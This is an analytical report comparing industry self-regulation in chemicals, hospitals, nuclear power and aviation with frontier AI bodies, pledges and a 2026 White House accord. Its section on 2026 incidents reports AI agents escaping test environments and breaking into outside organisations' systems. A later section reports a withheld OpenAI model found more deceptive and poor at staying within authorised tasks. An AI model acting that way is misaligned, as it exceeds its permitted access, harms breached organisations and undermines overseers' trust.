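The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. After a decade, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

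King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's total with what was normal for its size and branch of the industry. Firms with dirtier plants by this measure were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. After 1990, members improved more slowly than comparable non-members, though the gap was only about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement.

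When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, when membership grew only from 130 to 160, so it could easily have missed a real effect. They were therefore more confident that Responsible Care had not sped up members' improvement than that it had slowed it.

Responsible Care may still have affected the rest of the industry. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members reduced emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about two for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and others to companies outside it. If so, the comparison with non-members understates its effect.

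### Correcting for firms' choice to join

Selection could bias such comparisons in either direction, depending on whether firms joined because they already planned to clean up or because they were struggling to do so.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for circumstances that made a plant's owner more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant itself. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains that a firm joins as a whole, so conditions at one plant can bring all its other plants into the programme. For example, if regulators make a company clean up its New Jersey plant, the company has already paid for some of what Responsible Care requires, so joining costs it less. If it joins, its Louisiana plant also enters the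 programme, for reasons unrelated to that plant.

In a hypothetical example, researchers divide similar Louisiana plants into two groups. Owners in the first group face strict rules at their plants in other states, and 60% of the group's Louisiana plants belong to members. Owners in the second group face lenient rules elsewhere, and 20% of its plants belong to members. Average pollution is 106 units in the first group and 100 in the second. If strict rules in other states affect pollution at the Louisiana plants only by making their owners more likely to join, the 40-point difference in membership caused the 6-unit difference in pollution. Membership would therefore raise a plant's pollution by 6 ÷ 0.40, or 15 units.

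Plants whose owners took part in Responsible Care emitted an estimated 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so joining set back a plant's pollution reductions by nearly four years.

The raw figures had shown the opposite, and the association could have published them as proof of success. According to the draft, air pollution relative to plant size fell by 11.8% a year among participants between 1990 and 2000, and by 2.6% among non-participants. Participants may have improved faster partly because they started out dirtier. King and Lenox found that dirty firms tend to improve faster, perhaps because they have more cheap improvements left to make.

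The main weakness of the adjusted estimate is its assumption that conditions at one plant don't affect pollution at another. If a company responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest production to Louisiana, pollution there would rise whether or not the company joined, and the researchers would wrongly blame Responsible Care. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The draft, which used fewer plants, found a 7–9% increase in air pollution intensity, and only in some versions of the analysis. Together, the two teams' results are good evidence that the early programme did not reduce pollution and weaker evidence that the programme increased it.

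The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, a study of 2,963 plants over the same years. Using a similar method, they estimated that joining prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, the estimate was only 0.66. The large difference between the two estimates suggests that the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

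Members may have acted on accidents but not on pollution because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and stops production, while routine legal emissions cost it much less. Lantern's members seem to act on warnings for a similar reason.

### What outside certification added

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that every member would need certification from independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. The auditors appeared to be the kind of informed outsiders that King and Lenox had suggested might be needed to stop members from shirking.

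*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other chemical plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

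The most likely reason is that companies could be certified without reaching any particular level of emissions. According to a 2013 draft of the emissions study, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, they had to show only that they had a management system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. The Joint Commission's AI certificate for hospitals has the same limitation.

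The timing also made an effect hard to detect. Some members had been through a voluntary review since 1996, and others could have started preparing as soon as the association announced the change. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities that Responsible Care had originally required, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do much of the same work. A statistically insignificant result does not rule out an effect, especially for accidents, which are rare.

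Certification of management systems sometimes works. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies of ISO 14001, the international environmental standard on which the association modelled its certification. Both found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. But companies choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas all Responsible Care members had to get certified, including those with little interest in improving.

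### Hospital accreditation

Uninspected hospitals are harder to find for comparison with accredited ones, because a hospital without accreditation can qualify for Medicare payments only if a state agency reviews it. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed. The study covered more than 4.2 million Medicare admissions for 15 medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, and adjusted for patients' health and for each hospital's size, location and other characteristics.

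| Outcome | Accredited | State-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical patients who died within 30 days | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Surgical patients who died within 30 days | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Medical patients readmitted within 30 days | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Surgical patients readmitted within 30 days | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, which is somewhat stronger than their numbers support. They tested four main outcomes, so they set a stricter significance threshold than usual for each, and the difference in deaths among medical patients narrowly missed it. That difference was 0.4 percentage points, or four deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of one to eight. It would be an important benefit if accreditation caused it.

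But the state-reviewed hospitals were mostly rural and much smaller. About 93% had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34% of those accredited by the Joint Commission. The researchers expected any remaining bias to favour accreditation, because hospitals with more money are more likely to choose it. The study's main weakness as a guide to industry bodies is that both groups were inspected, so it can compare private accreditation with state review but can't show what either achieves compared with no inspection.

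Different accreditors also seem to get similar results. Lam and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by its competitors. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared the Joint Commission with one competitor, DNV, across 1,043 larger hospitals. Only one of 24 outcomes differed significantly, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

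Pellegrini (2019) objected that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve. He cited a count of 170 studies of accreditation or certification, of which 135 had favourable results and four had negative ones. The objection is reasonable, since an inspector who checks infection control may do little for patients with heart failure. The count is less persuasive, because it weights weak and strong studies equally, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. A later review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies that measured patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits and five reported no effect. Some of the studies that found lower mortality compared hospitals by how closely they complied with accreditation standards, and well-run hospitals are probably better at both compliance and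 care.

Surprise inspections allow a fairer comparison because researchers can compare a hospital with itself. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals from three weeks before a Joint Commission visit until three weeks after it. According to Lam and colleagues' summary, patients admitted during the inspection week were less likely to die, but death rates then returned to their previous level. Staff apparently took more care while inspectors were watching. This is some of the best evidence that inspection can affect outcomes, but it suggests that a visit every few years may not change much between visits.

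### Compulsory surgical checklists

The same safety procedure can also have very different results depending on how organisations introduce it. In 2009, researchers reported that a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) checklist, which surgical teams complete together, had nearly halved deaths in the hospitals that tried it. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals in three-month periods before and after each hospital introduced one.

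| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO checklist, 2009 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The results were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which rules out a benefit as large as the earlier one but not a smaller one. If the checklists caused the whole drop in deaths, they saved about 64 lives in three months.

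Urbach and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but these figures came from their own staff. In an editorial covered in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, the surgeon and patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted such figures. At one Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only among those patients. This may partly be because surgeons have less time for a checklist in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die.

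Ontario also did not require formal team training, which hospitals in several of the more successful studies had provided. If the training was what made surgeons and nurses talk to each other, Ontario's hospitals may have adopted the checklist without the training that made it effective elsewhere.

The 2009 study may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. It had no comparison group, and staff may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching. The Ontario study had no comparison group either, but surgical results usually improve over time, which should have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

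### Nuclear power and aviation

People who think industry bodies can work often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear companies founded after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Teams that include experienced plant operators inspect each plant against standards that the companies helped write and promised to meet. INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report, the companies gave INPO ample authority to press individual members to change.

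The companies also have a financial interest in each other's safety. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator must help pay, through what the NRC calls retrospective premiums, if an accident at any plant causes damage beyond that plant's own insurance. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made companies realise they were effectively insuring one another. He also writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. An opinion blog is weak evidence for that claim, but if it is right, a company that left INPO could be unable to operate.

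The NRC backs INPO with its legal powers. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in 1991 that the NRC had access to INPO's evaluations but found no evidence that it used them in place of its own inspections. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Plant managers therefore had reason to fear that INPO would share its confidential criticism with the NRC if they ignored it.

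US nuclear safety has improved since INPO began. No US reactor has since had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. The industry report *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (NEI, 2020) describes improvements in worker safety and in measures of accident risk. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, judged INPO highly successful.

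It is much harder to show that INPO caused the improvement than to test Responsible Care. Every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. Federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience with the same reactors. The NRC and INPO jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety, so official accounts are not fully independent.

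The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) presents the same problem. Since the late 1990s, it has brought together the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines, manufacturers and unions to identify the main causes of crashes and agree on fixes. NHTSA (2016), which looked to aviation for lessons about car safety, described a linked programme that pools data from airlines responsible for 99% of US commercial operations. Suppose the data show that planes approaching one airport often trigger warnings that they are too close to the ground. CAST's members might agree to change the approach route and retrain pilots. Analysts could then check whether airlines had made the changes and whether the warnings had become less common.

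This tracking can provide good evidence about a particular fix, but the overall trend is harder to interpret. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reported that deaths per 100 million passengers on US airlines had fallen by 95% in 20 years, and listed CAST as one of several contributors. But flying was already getting safer. Werfelman (2024), in *Steady Improvement*, reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has fallen by about half every decade for five decades. That trend alone would give a 75% drop in 20 years. CAST may have contributed to the steeper US decline, but so may new cockpit technology and stricter FAA oversight.

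Airline deaths are also so rare that a single crash can sharply raise the yearly death rate. *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021) gives rates below 1 per 100 million people on board for each year from 2016 to 2020. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet. US airlines carry roughly a billion passengers a year, so that collision alone would raise the year's rate to about 6 per 100 million. Neither that collision nor several years without a crash can prove whether CAST works.

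### Features that accompany improvement

INPO has expert inspection, a credible threat of sanctions, shared liability for accidents, and a regulator that could act on its findings, all of which the early Responsible Care programme lacked. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who had helped study Responsible Care, wrote that effective programmes use outside pressure or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

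The measured results support some of these features more than others. Inspection seems to help when inspectors watch the work itself, as in the surprise hospital visits, but it did little for chemical plants when auditors examined management systems. The evidence for sanctions comes mostly from what happened in their absence. Without them, Responsible Care attracted dirtier firms and did not speed up their improvement. Antitrust law limits the penalties a trade association can impose on competitors, whereas FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers under federal law, can fine or expel them.

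Shared liability may matter because it gives good performers a reason to confront bad ones. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry. Chemical companies shared a reputation, but an association can protect a reputation through public relations without reducing pollution. Public relations cannot reduce the accident costs that nuclear companies share.

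A regulator that can step in is probably the hardest feature to replace. In 2010 the White House commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chair Bill Reilly said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). Having a regulator is not enough, since chemical plants had one too. INPO could give the NRC detailed evidence about a failing member, while Responsible Care's early members mostly graded themselves.

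CAST has a good record without having all four features. It has no inspectors and relies on members to carry out fixes voluntarily, though the FAA takes part and can regulate the members. Airlines may need less pressure because a crash is disastrous for the company involved. INPO and CAST have no non-members to compare with members, so researchers cannot tell which of their features made a difference.

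These findings may not carry over to AI at all, because the older industries had countable accidents and stable technology. A plane crash is obvious, and a chemical plant can measure its emissions. If an AI model gives a doctor bad advice, nobody may notice the error, because the patient could have gotten worse for many other reasons. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

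Researchers could count toxic emissions only because the government made plants report them, and it could require reports of AI failures too. AI's rapid change is a harder problem than the lack of such reports. An INPO inspector could apply lessons from one reactor to similar reactors for decades, and King and Lenox needed ten years of data on much the same plants. In a ten-year study of AI companies, the models from the first year would probably be out of use for most of the study.

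## Bodies that coordinate frontier AI companies

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have had an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2023. Its members tell each other about weaknesses and dangerous abilities in their models, but the Forum has not named a model that anyone delayed, altered or withdrew as a result. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body with wider functions, and six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls. That month OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed the company's own tests.

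### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* describes a non-profit that concentrates on severe risks to the public, such as models that help people make biological weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. The report lists no grounds for expelling a member. Four of the six board members have job titles in policy or public affairs, so other people at their companies probably decide whether to release a model.

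The Forum's revenue was $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025. For comparison, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), ten thousand times the Forum's 2025 revenue. Members can still exchange information through their own staff, but the Forum could not afford to test many frontier models itself.

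The Frontier Model Forum's workstreams cover biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and frontier AI frameworks, which are companies' policies on which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports through July 2026. Some directly address deployment decisions. For example, a brief from May 2025 describes an emerging consensus on how capable in biology a model must be before it needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. A company that applied this threshold might have to postpone a launch.

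The order of events suggests that the Forum mostly recorded what its leading members were already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, about a year before the Forum's brief on what a framework should contain. Amazon and Meta published theirs in February 2025, three months after the brief, and may well have used it. But at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, both had promised to publish frameworks, so the Forum is more likely to have influenced the content of their frameworks than the decision to publish them.

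The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which supports research with $12 million from the Forum's four founders and several philanthropists. The fund made 12 grants worth $4 million in its first round and 11 worth more than $5.2 million in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research. The test is probably the Forum's most direct way to influence a deployment decision, because a high score gives a company a specific reason to block some of a model's answers. The annual report says the test is available to companies' safety teams, but gives no example of a company that added a safeguard because of it.

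### What members share

In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, as set out on the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden). Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a nuclear weapon or acting autonomously in dangerous ways.

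Suppose Anthropic finds a jailbreak that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Under the agreement, it could send the prompt to the other members, and OpenAI could try it on its own models. If the prompt worked, OpenAI might train its models to refuse such requests or add a filter that blocks the answers. Either would be a deployment decision, since it would modify or restrict a system in use.

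The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said this had "supported firms' efforts to improve the safety and security" of their models. Members had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity.

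These claims are plausible because the companies stand to benefit from the exchange. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so a warning helps the recipient protect its own product, much as members of the child-safety programme Lantern use each other's warnings to remove offenders. But in its update, the Forum does not report how many warnings, recipients or fixes there were, or name any model that changed. The agreement and the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share their most serious problems or only those that are easy to admit.

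The Forum could publish useful totals without revealing any prompts. In a hypothetical year, members might share 20 jailbreaks, each with five other companies, for a total of 100 warnings. If 40 of those warnings exposed weaknesses in the recipients' models, and the recipients fixed 30 of them, that would show the warnings were relevant. If recipients had already found 12 of those 30 weaknesses, the exchange could account for at most 18 fixes. Lantern already publishes totals of this kind, though without the last figure.

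In February the Forum also planned to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. This would help, since a dangerous jailbreak is just as dangerous in a non-member's model.

### The 2026 incidents

AI agents from several companies entered outside organisations' computer systems in 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

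All three companies belong to the Forum, and its agreement covers cyberattack abilities and autonomous behaviour. A warning that agents were getting out of test environments would have been valuable to every other member. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, explains how the incidents became public. It attributes the information to independent researchers, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI developers and the companies their agents had breached, and describes no role for the Forum.

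The Forum may still have helped in private. Members could have exchanged technical details after the first incident and prevented others, with no public record of it. Three members had similar failures, but this does not prove that they ignored each other's warnings, because some incidents may have happened before anyone noticed the first. To settle this, the Forum would have to publish when members discovered each incident and when they told the others.

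The law did not fill the gap either. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with competitors. GovAI recommends reporting near misses, independently investigating serious cases, and checking that developers have made the changes they promised. It also recommends testing protections for developers that report early and candidly. The Forum could start sharing lessons from near misses without waiting for a law, though a company could withhold its worst cases.

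### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to test frontier models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees US brokerage firms. Under the terms described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit a model up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if models became too dangerous, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

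The White House considered a similar plan, and officials drafted an executive order. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the technology publication The Information, 李 writes that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working together on a standards body.

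The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies were going ahead with the group without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out safety promises they had already made. This could be very useful, because vague promises have long made it hard to check what AI companies do.

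By late September, the working group had discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not approached all of them. It had also not decided who could join or whether the authority would test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before deployment. Some in the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more.

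Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had set out what powers the authority would have to enforce its rules on members. If its testers found that a model could help an amateur make a virus, the developer might still be free to release it.

Testing also has difficulties that better rules cannot remove. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate may no longer be accurate once a model changes. A body with early access to every company's models would also be a prime target for spies. Companies currently decide release by release whether to give outside testers access, under confidentiality agreements, so an authority with no guaranteed access would see only what its members chose to show it.

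### How FINRA differs

FINRA's name makes the plan sound more authoritative than its terms have so far justified. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that dislikes its rules cannot simply leave and keep trading for the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion usually ends its business with the public.

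| | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary, for companies that meet its criteria | Undecided | Compulsory for nearly all firms that trade for the public |
| Government supervision | None | None | SEC |
| Checks on members | None published | Standards for testing; its own tests undecided | Inspections and investigations |
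| Penalties | None published | Not set out | Fines, suspension and expulsion |

Expulsion would also be harder to use in AI. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, so losing one has little effect on it. If the Standards Authority expelled Google, it would lose one of its three founders and probably a large share of its budget, and Google could keep releasing models. Hassabis's original proposal dealt with this by eventually making tests a condition of deployment. That step requires the government, but the current plan has dropped the government's role.

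Even FINRA's powers do not deter all misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Around half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found new work in the industry within a year. Some firms seemed to specialise in hiring advisers with misconduct records.

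The study shows that compulsory membership and the power to expel are not enough if offenders can easily find another employer. It cannot show how much misconduct there would have been without FINRA, and there might have been far more. The study was possible only because regulators publish brokers' disciplinary records. The three AI companies have not promised anything comparable, and without public findings researchers could not test whether the authority deterred anyone.

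### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). Mascellino reports that it calls for four layers of checking. A company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that the controls work, and a committee of independent directors should oversee everyone involved. Large banks divide responsibility for their models in much the same way.

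The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. A government task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and former SEC chairman, took charge of the next steps. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter in October.

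In September the accord had no dates. The task force met the companies on 3 December, and the White House then published the deadlines below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The December statement names SpaceX instead of xAI. The right-hand column gives unofficial suggestions for how outsiders could check each commitment.

| Deadline | Commitment | Evidence outsiders could ask for |
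|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its head, size and reporting line |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and terms of work |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The published roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | The date and a summary of its findings |

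The dates improve on the September text. Six companies each have five commitments, so by February 2027 journalists could try to check 30 items, as safety groups once counted cars with automatic brakes. But the items are mostly about formal adoption. A company could meet every deadline without changing a model, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The wording on board review is also noncommittal. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to have" the committee meet.

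The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to adopt the standards for the controls those auditors will examine. The Standards Authority, which is supposed to certify auditors, is unlikely to be running by then, so each company will probably choose its first auditor without any shared test of competence. And since companies write their own minimum standards, an auditor might confirm that a company follows its rules without asking whether the rules are strict enough. Audits of that kind had no measurable effect on chemical companies' emissions.

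The membership of these bodies only partly overlaps. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are in the Forum and signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft are in the Forum but did not sign, while Nvidia and xAI signed but are not on the Forum's board. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which is already the Forum's job and would also be the authority's. If the three efforts produce different standards, a company could choose whichever suits it.

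### How companies kept earlier pledges

The accord follows a series of promises that outsiders have scored. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release, protect them from theft and report their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored each company's public conduct against a detailed rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half.

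Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Like the Brennan Center's ratings of the elections accord, these scores depend on what companies disclosed, so some of the zeros may reflect secrecy rather than poor security. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, but they could let an outside auditor inspect them and publish only the verdict, which is why the accord's auditors could be valuable.

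The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for much stricter control of AI, publishes a broader *AI Safety Index*, in which independent experts grade the leading companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, C+. None of the eight companies got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute's views may have influenced what the index measures, and the grades partly reflect how ambitious the experts judged a company's plans to be. They are therefore weaker evidence than the White House study of whether companies kept their promises. They also predate the incidents of 2026.

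Companies keep making new pledges. On 4 December 2026, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for developing AI responsibly that followed a meeting with King Charles III. It is harder to judge whether companies follow these principles than whether they meet the accord's deadlines.

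### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a much clearer deployment decision on 28 September, the day before the accord. It confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because internal tests had found that the model did not meet safety standards (Digital Journal, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*, 2026). Reuters said the release had been due in October and attributed the decision to shortfalls in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

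OpenAI presented the decision as based on its own standards. The accord did not exist yet, the Standards Authority was still a plan, and neither report credits the Forum. The Forum's work on frameworks and testing could have influenced OpenAI's standards, but OpenAI had been publishing its own framework since 2023 and helped write the Forum's guidance.

Outside pressure may have mattered more. By late September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, lawmakers and the public were alarmed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Altman also said the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI therefore had commercial and political reasons to avoid another failure. It later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, and it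 released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Users waited some weeks longer and got a different model.

The case shows that a frontier company can hold back a finished product without a consortium telling it to, but it gives less reason to rely on companies' own judgement. According to Basu, the New York Times reported the day after OpenAI's announcement that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its agents started breaking into other organisations' computers. OpenAI apparently listened to its own experts in this case but ignored them in another. Outsiders cannot see the test results or the pass mark, so they can't judge whether GPT-6.1 narrowly missed a demanding standard or badly failed a modest one, or whether a competitor would have released a model with the same results.

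### Arguments over self-regulation

Supporters of an industry body argue that only the companies have the money and expertise to do the work. Hassabis wrote that funding would need to be substantial and come mostly from industry, to pay for top researchers and enough computing power for large-scale tests, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). This is hard to dispute while the Forum operates on $3 million a year. But testers may avoid upsetting the companies that pay them. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares such testers to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

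As a remedy, the article proposes separate sources of funding. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons, while only neutral funders would pay for defining what counts as safe. This seems better than relying on independent directors alone. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from industry, but critics still worry that the public governors' interests can shift over time.

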